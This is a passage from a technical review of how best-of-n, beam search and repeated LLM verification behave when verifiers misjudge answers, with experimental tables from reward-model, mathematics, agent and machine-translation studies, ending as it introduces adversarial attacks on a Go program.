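| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +12.4 | +13.1 | +21.1 | +16.2 | +26.7 | +21.7 |

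On GSM8K, pessimism helped most with the weakest reward model, but accuracy there was barely better than a single draw. Pessimism avoided the harm but gained little from the verifier. The best β should do at least this well, because a very large β reproduces the generator's ordinary answers. With the two larger reward models, best-of-n matched or slightly beat pessimism on GSM8K, and many of the other differences are within the margin of error.

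The table compares the method with best-of-n at 8,192 draws, not at the n where best-of-n performs best, so it does not show that the method reaches a higher peak. Huang and colleagues expected little difference on these tasks because their theory shows that a well-tuned best-of-n is already close to optimal when answers are either right or wrong. *From Curiosity to Caution* calls the method too conservative and also notes that it struggles to beat best-of-n at the best n.

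### Softer selection

*Soft best-of-n* draws n candidates and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(θ × score). At θ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and at very large θ the rule becomes ordinary best-of-n. With θ = 2 and the four kennel solutions, it has a 55 percent chance of picking 147, a 37 percent chance of picking 56 and an 8 percent chance of picking 49. Unlike pessimistic sampling, it gives even the lowest-scoring candidate some chance of being picked.

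Khalaf and colleagues' method for choosing θ, HedgeTune, requires a sample of answers with both verifier scores and true scores. The true scores could come from a stronger judge that is too expensive for routine use. HedgeTune ranks the answers by verifier score and looks for the θ at which rank and true quality have zero covariance among the answers that the rule would select. Sharper selection improves true quality below that θ, where higher-ranked answers still tend to be better, and reduces it above that θ.

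The same method can choose n for ordinary best-of-n, but it assumes that true quality has at most one turning point. With best-of-n, quality can have two, so the method could settle on the wrong one.

Khalaf and colleagues simulated a verifier on 60,000 responses to one prompt. The verifier was exact except among its top-scoring responses, where a higher score meant lower quality. When this reversal covered the top 5 percent, soft selection at the best θ achieved about 10 percent more true reward than best-of-n once both used about 50 draws or more.

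They also trained small reward models on comparisons labelled by a larger one, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong, and applied them to 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. Where best-of-n performance rose and then fell as n grew, soft selection with a well-chosen θ reached the same peak and did not decline. Where the verifier was misleading from the start, the best θ was zero, which ignores the verifier. These results support using softer selection to avoid the decline, but not to get better answers than best-of-n at its best n.

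Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution. It closely approximates exponential weighting and has only one setting to tune. Without tuning, however, the true quality of its outputs peaks and then falls, much as it does with best-of-n.

Khattar and colleagues tried soft selection on all 60 of their simulated robot-arm tasks, with 75 candidate movements per decision. The table compares always choosing the top-scoring movement with soft selection at the best of four sharpness values.

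| Verifier's fault | Safe completion, top score | Safe completion, soft | Violations, top score | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced objects | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| Arm too weak | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |

The gains are modest, and they are probably somewhat inflated because Khattar and colleagues chose the best setting on the same tasks used to measure it. Each percentage is based on 600 episodes, so the difference between two percentages has a standard error of up to 2.9 points. The best selection sharpness also differed between faults, and very soft selection lost most of the benefit of having a verifier.

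Two of the soft results are higher than the 49.8 percent achieved by always taking the top score from an exact verifier. Softer selection may therefore have benefits beyond offsetting the verifier's errors. The verifier scored movements over only five control steps, and the movement that scores best over that span is not always the best one for the whole task. Chance could also explain part of the difference.

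Khattar and colleagues then reweighted the verifier's safety and progress scores. They fitted the two weights to the true scores of saved movements, which requires an exact simulator. On the hardest tasks near human hands, with the arm modelled as too strong, reweighting raised safe completions at 75 candidates from 34 out of 50 with soft selection alone to 43. Across 57 tasks not used in the fitting, the safe completion rate rose only from 52.3 to 53.9 percent. With the arm modelled as too weak, both safe completion and violations got worse.

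### Penalties for unreliable scores

Softer selection discounts all high scores alike. A more selective rule would lower only the scores that are likely to be wrong. The earlier way to find them was to train several reward models and see where they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this using either the lowest score or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. They found that both reduced overoptimization in best-of-n.

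The benefit of using an ensemble depends on how independent its members' errors are. Suppose four reward models each overrate 1 percent of candidates. If the errors are independent, all four overrate only one candidate in 100 million, and taking the lowest score avoids the other overestimates. If all four overrate the same candidates, the lowest score is also too high. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because their members often make similar mistakes. A developer must also train and run every member.

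*From Curiosity to Caution* looks for unreliable scores with a single reward model. It trains a small second network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal features on the generator's ordinary answers. The predictor should be accurate on familiar kinds of answer and inaccurate on unusual ones, where the reward model is more likely to be wrong. The search then picks the candidate with the highest value of

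score − λ × (prediction error)²,

where λ now sets the strength of the penalty. Training the predictor takes problems and sampled answers, but no labels for which answers are right. Choosing λ well still requires some labelled results.

The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator and OASST as the reward model. The predictor learned only from answers to GSM8K training problems, so the other two benchmarks test the penalty on unfamiliar problems. One of them, BIG-Bench Hard, contains varied reasoning tasks outside mathematics.

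| Benchmark | Measure | Score only | Score and penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Peak accuracy | 79.3% | 82.6% | 81.3% |
| GSM8K | Accuracy at n = 512 | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | Peak accuracy | 11.5% | 12.3% | 13.6% |
| MATH-500 | Accuracy at n = 512 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Peak accuracy | 17.3% | 18.5% | 22.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Accuracy at n = 512 | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

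On GSM8K, the penalty raised the peak by about 3 points and prevented most of the decline. On the other two benchmarks, the penalty worked best with the reward model's score left out, which meant the search returned the most typical-looking answer. That result is stronger evidence that this reward model was inaccurate on those problems than that the penalty corrected its errors.

Some of the improvement may come from formatting. In one example from the paper, the reward model ranked a wordy, wrong and badly formatted answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. On a different problem, the penalty raised a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. A preference for typical answers helps when wrong answers tend to have unusual formatting. But it offers little protection against a common mistake, such as counting one dog of each breed, and it can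 penalise a correct solution that takes an unusual approach.

The predictor's training target and size also affect accuracy. When the predictor learned the features of a randomly initialised network, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9 percent, compared with 81.0 percent when it learned the reward model's own features. Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's features more accurately but made the selected answers slightly worse, probably because they also predicted the features of unusual answers well, so their errors no longer distinguished those answers from typical ones.

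### Keeping dissimilar branches

Joo and Klabjan designed maximin selection to stop variations of one overrated idea from filling a whole beam. Instead of keeping the m highest-scoring partial solutions, it keeps the set of m with the highest value of

total score − B × √(sum of similarities over all ordered pairs).

The second term is the set's largest possible total error, with B as before, so the rule picks the set whose worst-case total quality is highest.

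For example, suppose a beam search of width two is choosing among three openings to the kennel problem. The false opening "The dogs eat 5 + 3 = 8 kilograms a day" scores 0.90, a paraphrase of it scores 0.88, and the true opening "the Shepherds eat 3 × 5 = 15 kilograms a day" scores 0.80. The two false openings have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.2 to the true one. With B = 0.3, the false pair is worth 1.78 − 0.59 = 1.19, and the first false opening together with the true one is worth 1.70 − 0.46 = 1.24. Ordinary beam search keeps the two false openings because they have the highest scores, while maximin selection keeps the pair that includes the true one.

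The method measures similarity using the process reward model's internal representation of each partial solution. Ideally, a developer would estimate B from examples with known true scores. The experiments had none, so Joo and Klabjan estimated B from how much the verifier's scores varied within each solution. Finding the best set exactly is too slow for large searches, but an approximate method added only about 0.3 percent to the running time.

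Joo and Klabjan tested two small generators, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini, with budgets of 16 and 64 partial solutions on GSM8K, MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. Maximin selection was best in ten of the 16 settings and tied for best in four. They report average gains of 17 to 35 percent over ordinary beam search with the same verifier.

These percentages are relative gains, and the averages calculated from the paper's accuracies are smaller, between 3 and 28 percent depending on the generator and budget. The largest gains are on the AIME sets, which have only 30 problems each. With Qwen at the smaller budget, accuracy on the 2024 set rose from 8.9 to 16.7 percent, or between two and three more problems. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.2 to 4.4 points and averaged about 2.

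Maximin selection also matched or beat best-of-n in every setting, by up to 4.5 points. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with beam search, because Cinquin and colleagues had found that guided search often fails to beat best-of-n. The experiment tested only two budgets, so it cannot show whether accuracy would eventually fall in a larger search.

In a test on 100 problems, random noise added to the verifier's scores harmed maximin selection less than it harmed ordinary beam search. The method's accuracy depended on how it measured similarity. It was 79 percent with the standard measure, which compares only the direction of the internal representations, and 74 percent with ordinary distance, below the 76 percent of beam search without a penalty. Fixed values of B gave accuracies between 71 and 78 percent.

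### Backtracking from overrated steps

A search can also undo a bad step. VGB, a random walk developed by Rohatgi and colleagues, does this to keep small verifier errors from building up. They tested it on small tasks. In one, a language model trained mostly on square brackets had to complete a string that began with 16 round brackets, so that all the brackets matched. They compared VGB with methods that choose among several candidate blocks of text at a time, varying the block length and using up to 32 candidates per block. No setting of these methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety.

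In another task, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function, with an exact check at the end. Both VGB and step-by-step sampling without backtracking returned only valid test cases, so they were compared on how closely they matched the target mixture of test cases. VGB came closer to the target distribution of lengths, with an error of 70 compared with 92. The two methods matched the target mixture of data types about equally well.

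Backtracking mostly required more computation than simpler sampling. One exception was an artificial task in which the verifier could judge many steps only after the next few had been written. On that task, VGB found correct strings faster than step-by-step sampling, and its advantage grew with string length. These experiments support the theory about preserving a mixture of outputs, but they do not test whether VGB solves more mathematics problems than best-of-n with a process reward model.

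### Planning the budget

A developer can also keep the selection rule simple and choose the size of the search more carefully. Iyengar's method for this, SPLIT, starts with a pilot sample of problems, each with several answers (typically 8 to 64) that are labelled right or wrong and scored by the verifier. SPLIT uses the pilot to estimate how difficulty and the verifier's error rates vary between problems, and how often different generators fail on the same problems. It then uses the success formula to predict the result of each possible plan, including which generators to use, how many answers to draw and how strict the verifier should be, and picks the best plan within the budget.

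Iyengar calibrated the plans on half the problems in each dataset and tested them on the other half. SPLIT came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. For example, always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH because small budgets were too small for even one of its answers. SPLIT drew three answers from a smaller model instead.

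For an agent that repairs software, the best plan used no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. Planning can improve on a fixed search rule in this way because a stricter threshold can raise the precision that limits a long search.

Planning works better than forecasting because it only requires ranking the plans correctly. On MATH with a simulated verifier, the largest error in predicted success averaged 11.1 points, but the chosen plans were only 0.54 points worse than the best because most of the error affected all plans alike. This gap rose to 1.69 points when Iyengar assumed that errors were independent. On the software repairs, assuming the same verifier error rates for every problem raised the gap from 0.33 to 2.36 points.

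The method requires more than the others tested here, since someone must label the pilot answers and the pilot problems must resemble the later ones. Its advantage over a simple rule can also be small. On programming contest problems with real tests, always using the strongest model was only 0.3 points worse than SPLIT, a difference that chance could explain.

A search that picks at random among accepted answers loses nothing by stopping at the first one, which saves computation and needs no labels. On the programming contest problems, Iyengar found that stopping early gave nearly the same success rate while using 5 to 25 percent less of the budget. Spending the savings on problems that still had no accepted answer raised the success rate by an average of 0.56 points, to about the level of the best fixed plan chosen in hindsight.

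## Experiments that spend more on the verifier

A fixed verifier limits the success rate of a long search, but a developer can also use more computation to check each candidate. The verifier in an earlier example accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of wrong ones, which limits success to 69 percent. Suppose the developer calls this verifier nine times on each candidate and takes the majority verdict. If the calls err independently, the majority accepts 99.9 percent of correct answers and 0.09 percent of wrong ones, and the limit rises to 99.6 percent.

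### Two hundred solutions and fifty checks

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) tested how much repeated checking can achieve with one general model and no special training. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions to each problem and then checked each solution up to 50 times. In each check, the model rewrote the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, looked for errors, and judged the solution right or wrong. A solution's score was the share of checks it passed. If the top three solutions had nearly equal scores but different answers, the model also compared each pair 100 times, and the search returned the solution that won the most comparisons.

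The table gives the number of problems solved. LiveBench is a benchmark designed to exclude problems that models saw in training. o1-preview is an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering.

| Benchmark (problems) | One answer | Majority vote of 200 | Checks only | Checks and comparisons | o1-preview, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15) | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 457 | 467 | 428 |
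| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 125 | 135 | 131 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 94 | 97 | 95 |

Each figure comes from a single run, so the gain of four problems over voting on AIME could be luck, though the gain of 22 on LiveBench Reasoning is much less likely to be. The comparison with o1-preview is less reliable because it uses published scores. When Zhao and colleagues ran o1-preview themselves, it scored 77 percent on LiveBench Reasoning, compared with 69 percent for the search, but it scored below its published result on AIME.

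On one AIME problem, checking the solutions singled out a correct answer that majority voting would have missed. Only one of the 200 solutions reached the correct answer, 601, while 124 gave the answer 1. The correct solution passed 98 percent of its checks, compared with 36 percent for solutions that answered 1 and 76 percent for those with the next-highest-scoring answer.

Both the quality and the number of checks mattered. When the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash checked the same model's solutions, the search solved 456 MATH problems and 119 LiveBench Math problems, about as many as voting. The search still beat voting on the other two benchmarks.

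The full procedure generates about 130 million tokens for an AIME problem, which cost roughly $650 at the time. Discarding weak solutions after ten checks reduced the cost to about $200, and using Flash as the checker reduced it to $12.

### Are larger pools easier to check?

Zhao and colleagues argue that generating more candidates can make selection easier, even though it gives the verifier more chances to make a mistake. Some correct solutions are rigorous and clearly written, while others reach the right answer with gaps or minor slips. A larger pool is more likely to contain a clear solution that the verifier can recognise. They call this effect *implicit scaling*.

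To test it, they used only problems with at least one correct candidate, so rising coverage could not explain an improvement. They also left out problems that voting already solved and problems whose candidates were almost always all right or all wrong. With 50 checks per solution and no pairwise comparisons, accuracy on the remaining problems rose as the pool grew.

This result supports the claim that selection improved, but it does not show that the model scored any particular solution more accurately. Suppose 20 percent of candidates are correct, and a quarter of those are so clearly correct that they get the top score. The verifier scores the other correct candidates no differently from wrong ones. When the pool contains a correct candidate, the search returns one 56 percent of the time with 10 candidates and 94 percent of the time with 50. The verifier is the same in both cases, but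 the larger pool is more likely to contain a clearly correct solution.

A larger pool also contains more persuasive wrong solutions. If 1 percent of candidates are wrong but outscore the clear correct ones, as in the earlier best-of-n example, accuracy falls to 13 percent with 200 candidates. Yano and colleagues described a contest between the best-scoring correct candidate and the best-scoring wrong one. Implicit scaling is the case where a larger pool favours the correct candidate, as it did with Gemini's checks for up to 200 candidates.

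In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to score solutions to mathematics problems. When they used its scores alone to pick an AIME solution, accuracy soon levelled off and then fell as the number of candidate solutions grew.

### Reasoning before the verdict

A verifier that writes out its reasoning can catch errors that a quick score misses. When Zhao and colleagues removed the instruction to rewrite each solution as a proof, the false positive rate rose from 7 to 12 percent on solutions to just six AIME problems, but only from 17 to 18 percent on MATH solutions.

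In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write a step-by-step check before giving its verdict. GPT-4o wrote the training examples with access to the reference solutions, and Singhi and colleagues kept only the checks that reached the right verdict. With 32 checks per solution, the trained verifier matched majority voting on MATH using a quarter as many solutions.

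*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied similar ideas to agents, which carry out long tasks such as fixing software or running computer commands. Its verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads two attempts at a task side by side and rates each on a 20-point scale. Using only the most likely rating, as an ordinary judge does, produced ties in 27 percent of comparisons. Averaging all 20 ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each, eliminated the ties.

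Kwok and colleagues then measured how often the verifier, Gemini, scored a successful attempt above a failed one on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. A single evaluation was right 74.7 percent of the time, and the average of 16 was right 77.5 percent. They attribute the small gain to biases that the evaluations share on harder examples. Giving Gemini a written analysis by a stronger model, GPT-5.5, raised the accuracy of a single evaluation to 80.1 percent.

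The verifier also improved the final results. On Terminal-Bench, using it to choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 raised the success rate from 83.1 to 86.5 percent, while perfect choices would have reached 92.1 percent. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, using it to choose among one attempt from each of three models solved 78.2 percent. The three models averaged 76.1 percent, the best of them solved 76.8 percent, and perfect choices would have solved 84.4 percent. Using the verifier therefore solved about seven more issues than always using the best model. Across the two benchmarks, it achieved between a quarter and two fifths of the possible gain over the average attempt. The pools of attempts were too small to reveal a decline from overoptimization.

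### Comparing candidates with one another

Comparison helps because errors are likely where two solutions differ. In the kennel problem, a solution that answers 56 may look sound by itself. Comparing it with one that answers 147 shows that the number of dogs needs checking. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, comparing the top solutions lifted the search above voting on MATH, where those solutions all passed nearly 90 percent of their checks.

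Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation, since 20 candidates make 190 pairs. Kwok and colleagues first compare each candidate with two others and then compare all of them with a few leaders. They tested this on 20 attempts at each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, where an average attempt succeeded 52.6 percent of the time. With one leader per task, 2,570 comparisons raised success to 65.8 percent. Comparing all pairs raised it to 67.4 percent but took 13,111 comparisons, so the shorter method achieved most of the improvement with about a fifth of the comparisons.

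A verifier can also take all the candidate solutions as input at once. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, trained a small network on the generator's internal representations of all the answers to a problem. Given 64 solutions per problem from AMC12, a high-school math competition, the network chose a correct answer 58.7 percent of the time. The best verifier that scored solutions separately, a larger process reward model with 7 billion parameters, reached 55.2 percent.

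Kim and colleagues also trained the same network on one solution at a time. This version did no better than a simple probe of the generator's internal state, which suggests that the improvement came from judging solutions together and not from the network's design. The benefit was clear only with 16 or more solutions, and all the tests were in mathematics. The network takes about 0.006 seconds to judge 16 solutions, compared with about 130 seconds for a language model that reads them all and writes out its choice.

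### Evidence from tools

Running a test or a calculation can give a verifier evidence that reading cannot. In one Terminal-Bench task, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its output. One failed attempt tested against a modified copy of the supplied database and never compared the new query's output with the original's on the supplied database itself. Kwok and colleagues' verifier read this attempt and a successful one 100 times, and ranked the successful one higher 77 times. A verifier that ran both queries on the supplied database could have compared their outputs, though the original query takes five minutes to run.

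A tool can catch only the kinds of errors it checks for. A calculator would find no error in the kennel solution that arrives at 56. Tests have the same limitation. Iyengar ran more than 80,000 programs on the public tests of a programming contest dataset. For most problems no wrong program passed, but for a minority a substantial share of wrong programs did, and rerunning the same tests would not have changed that.

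### Combining many weak verifiers

Verifiers may make different mistakes, so a combination could be more accurate than any one of them. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Weaver, which combines 33 reward models and language-model judges. The verifiers' success rates differed by up to 37.5 percentage points, so a plain average gives too much influence to the poor ones. When correct answers were available for every problem, weighting the verifiers by their accuracy improved selection by up to 11.2 points over the plain average.

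Weaver estimates the weights with very few labelled answers by measuring how often the verifiers agree. Suppose two verifiers err independently, and each is right 80 percent of the time on both correct and incorrect answers. They agree on 68 percent of candidates, because both are right on 64 percent and both are wrong on 4 percent. The calculation also works in reverse, so an agreement rate of 68 percent implies an accuracy of 80 percent. Weaver converts its verifiers' scores to yes-or-no votes, discards the least reliable verifiers, and solves a larger version of this problem for the rest.

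With Llama 3.3 70B as the generator, Weaver averaged 87.7 percent accuracy across several reasoning and mathematics benchmarks, compared with 86.7 percent for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. Saad-Falcon and colleagues then trained a model with 400 million parameters to reproduce Weaver's scores. The smaller model kept 98.7 percent of Weaver's accuracy while cutting the compute used for verification by up to 99.97 percent.

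The calculation's weakness is that it assumes the verifiers err independently. If the two verifiers in the example always made the same mistakes, they would agree on every candidate, and their calculated accuracy would be 100% even though each was wrong a fifth of the time. This may partly explain why Weaver did well on MATH-500 but poorly on GPQA in Iyengar's analysis.

### More candidates or more checks

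Computation spent on checking is no longer available for generating candidates. In Singhi and colleagues' experiments, a check could be twice as long as a solution, so they count S solutions with V checks each as

S × (1 + 2V)

units of cost. Four solutions with 32 checks each cost 260 units, slightly more than 256 unchecked solutions. The verifier that seemed to need a quarter as many solutions as voting therefore needed about 8 times as much computation to match it. Beating the best result from voting by 3.8 percent took 128 times as much.

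Checking helped at large budgets because voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions. It helped most on hard problems, where the relative improvement reached 30 percent. Singhi and colleagues found that the number of solutions should grow faster with the budget than the number of checks per solution. Under their fitted rule, when the budget grows tenfold, the number of solutions should grow about 3.7 times and the number of checks per solution 2.5 times.

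The comparison changes when the scoring model uses little compute. Montgomery and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter verifier reads a solution once and outputs a number, which adds only 2 percent to the compute needed to generate 32 solutions with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Heimdall, a reasoning verifier, uses more compute to check each of those solutions once than the model uses to generate them. The table gives accuracy with 32 solutions per problem.

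| Selection rule | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 67.0% | 51.9% | 56.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| Highest score | 79.1% | 60.8% | 63.9% |
| Vote weighted by score | 85.6% | 68.8% | 65.0% |

The low-compute scores were unreliable by themselves on AIME but improved voting. With equal compute on AIME 2025, combining them with voting beat the reasoning verifier up to roughly 35 solutions per problem. Above that, extra solutions added little and the reasoning verifier did better. The combined method's advantage varied a lot with running time, from 15.3 percent at 13.8 minutes to 2.8 percent at 15.7 minutes.

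Both studies compare checking with voting, which requires answers that can be matched. Two programs or two agents' attempts are rarely identical, so a developer who generates many of them can't simply pick the most common one. These comparisons therefore understate the value of checking for such tasks.

### Mistakes that judges share

The calculation at the start of this section assumed that each call errs independently. Iyengar tested this with the verdicts of eight language-model judges on solutions by Llama 3.1 70B. Of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, a third were accepted as correct by at least six of the eight judges. Running more of these judges on such an answer mostly produces more wrong verdicts.

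Iyengar describes each candidate by the share of calls that accept it. A majority of many calls accepts nearly every candidate whose share is above one half and rejects nearly every candidate below it. Extra calls therefore turn a judge's usual verdict into a near certainty, whether that verdict is right or wrong. With F₁ and Fₖ as the acceptance rates for wrong answers under one call and under a majority of k calls, and T₁ and Tₖ as the rates for correct answers, the extra calls lower precision exactly when

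Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁.

Taking a majority vote over many verifier calls can accept more wrong answers without lowering precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. In one of Iyengar's examples, 40 percent of candidates are correct, and voting raises the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 47 to 60 percent. If 90 percent of correct answers pass every call and the rest pass none, voting accepts no more correct answers than a single call does, and precision falls from 56 to 50 percent. But if each correct answer passes 60 percent of calls, voting over many calls accepts all of them, and precision rises from 46 to 53 percent.

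For the real judges, Iyengar drew one of the eight at random for each call and compared one call with a majority of nine.

| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | multiplied by 1.05 | multiplied by 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers | multiplied by 1.03 | multiplied by 1.07 |
| Change in success (points) | −0.3 to +0.1 | +1.2 to +4.8 |

On MATH-500, the condition for harm held overall and on 61 percent of individual problems, but the losses and gains nearly cancelled, so the extra verifier calls were more wasteful than harmful. On GPQA, the extra calls raised the limit on precision for 86 percent of questions, and the benefit grew from 1.2 points with 4 candidates to 4.8 points with 64.

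Even on GPQA, making nine verifier calls was not always the best use of compute. When each call took as much compute as a new candidate, always using nine calls fell 3.8 points short of the best plan, and always using one fell 2.6 points short. On MATH-500, the shortfalls were 1.7 points for nine calls and 0.1 points for one. Iyengar therefore uses a labelled pilot to choose the number of calls.

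### When another check helps

Taking the majority of repeated evaluations corrects occasional errors by a verifier that is usually right. In the database task, Kwok and colleagues' verifier ranked the successful attempt higher in 77 of 100 evaluations, so a majority of nine would choose it about 97 percent of the time. If the verifier had ranked the failed attempt higher 77 times, the majority would have been wrong about 97 percent of the time.

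Zhao and colleagues found that checking a solution five times instead of once helped a stronger verifier but hurt a weaker one. They tested both on a set of difficult solutions left over from their searches. Taking the consensus of five calls raised the share of wrong answers that o1-preview caught from 69 to 79 percent, but lowered the share that Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught from 22.5 to 17.5 percent.

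How the search combines the verdicts also matters. In Zhao and colleagues' AIME example, the correct solution passed 98 percent of its checks and the next-best solutions passed 76 percent. A majority vote over many checks would accept them all. Averaging the checks preserves the difference, so the search can choose the correct solution by taking the highest average. This works only if the best correct solution passes more often than every wrong one in the pool, but it doesn't have to pass more than half its checks.

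If a wrong solution regularly passes more checks than the correct ones, only a different kind of check can expose it. Running the code, comparing it with a rival solution or using a stronger model can provide evidence that the earlier checks lacked. Changing the verifier can help even when extra calls do not. On MATH-500, nine judge calls were no better than one, but Weaver's combined scores selected correct answers more often than the judges did.

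These experiments provide little evidence about much larger searches. Zhao and colleagues checked 200 solutions per problem, Singhi and colleagues up to 256, and Kwok and colleagues no more than 20. The decline that Cobbe and colleagues measured with a simpler verifier began beyond 400. Wrong solutions that pass every check may be too rare to appear in most pools of this size but common enough to appear in a pool of 10,000, and more checks of the same kind would not remove them. Testing this directly by checking 10,000 solutions 50 times each would cost about $32,500 per problem at the price of Zhao and colleagues' full procedure.

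## What search systems in use have shown

Systems built to get results often search for much longer than these experiments did, so they can reveal verifier errors that a pool of 200 solutions would miss. They usually give weaker evidence about the effect of search itself, because a shorter search might have returned the same bad result with a high score. Showing that more search did harm requires running the system at several search budgets or comparing it with independent samples from the same generator, using the same amount of compute. People also choose which runs to describe, so published failures are a poor guide to how common failures are.

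### Looking further ahead in games

Traditional game programs use *minimax* search. They follow the possible moves to a fixed depth, score the resulting positions with an approximate evaluation function, and work backwards, assuming each player picks the move with the best score. *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) proved that in an infinite class of artificial games, searching deeper makes the choice of move more and more random, unless the search reaches the end of the game. Programmers had expected deeper search to give better moves.

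In the simplest of these games, every position offers two moves. A player in a winning position has one move that keeps the win and one that loses it, and a player in a losing position loses either way. Suppose the evaluation function labels each position a win or a loss and is right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors. The chance of choosing the winning move is then:

| Search depth in moves | Correct choice |
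|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 6 | 67% |
| 8 | 59% |
| 10 | 53% |

At each turn, minimax takes the best score for the player to move, so one overrated position can change the result. According to Nau, these errors make it increasingly likely that all the available moves get the same score, so the program has to choose at random. In the example, the two moves tie 18 percent of the time at depth 1 and 64 percent at depth 10.

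Deeper search did not appear to make chess and checkers programs play worse, and later work looked for the reason. Abramson (2013) ran a game program with two evaluation functions in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*. Deeper search made play worse when the function recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it recognised them at various levels. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) eliminated the effect in a model with real-valued scores and a suitable description of their errors.

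*When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) found situations in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and a sliding-tile puzzle where looking further ahead leads to worse moves. According to a summary of that work in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022), the effect is strongest when there are many moves, neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and the evaluation function gives few distinct scores. In most real games, neighbouring positions have similar enough values for deeper search to help.

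Nguyen and Ramanujan also prove that Monte Carlo tree search can get worse with a larger budget, even with perfect scores, but their theorem applies only when the search very strongly favors rarely visited moves. With a budget of 1,000 positions, the exploration setting that controls this must be at least about 8,500, whereas values near 1 are common. In experiments on artificial games, they found declines under a wider range of conditions.

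### Wider beams in machine translation

Neural translation programs gave a clearer example. They score each translation by the model's own probability for it, without a separate verifier. A wider beam search finds translations with higher probabilities, but *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) reported that quality fell beyond some width in almost all of the eight language pairs tested. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. The main cause of the decline was that wider beams produced shorter translations.

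Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used exact search to find the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. Adding a word can only lower a translation's probability, so their program could safely drop any partial translation that was already less probable than a complete one. They measured quality with BLEU, which compares a translation's wording with a human reference on a scale from 0 to 100.

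| Search | BLEU | Most probable translation missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable next word only | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty. If the model gives each word of a good 20-word translation a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, which is lower than that of an empty translation with a probability of 0.001. A beam of 10 usually misses the empty translation because stopping immediately is rarely among the ten most probable first steps. The model and its scores were the same in every row, so the more thorough search caused the collapse.

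Dividing a translation's log-probability by its length removes much of the bias towards short outputs. On a subset of the sentences, this correction raised exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 BLEU, still slightly below the 37.0 that ordinary beam search scored with a width of 10 and no correction. Koehn and Knowles also found that quality fell at large beam widths even with a similar correction.

Length only partly explains why wide beams produce worse translations. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) argues that the most probable output is often a poor translation for other reasons. A sentence can have many acceptable translations that share the probability between them, so the single most probable output need not resemble any of them. *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) proposes that narrow beams favour text that spreads information evenly, as people tend to do,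 and that the model's score lacks this preference. Adding the preference to the score reduced the loss of quality at wide beams.

Some newer systems select translations with a learned quality metric. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found that both the metric used for selection and other neural metrics overrated the chosen translations compared with human ratings. A second learned metric is therefore not a reliable check on the results. People rated translations selected with several metrics together more highly than those selected with a single metric.

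### Go programs and the positions they misjudge

A modern Go program uses a learned value network to estimate who will win from a position. Monte Carlo tree search uses these estimates to decide which moves to examine further, so a wrong estimate can steer the search away from the move that matters. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such errors in KataGo, then the strongest public Go program.

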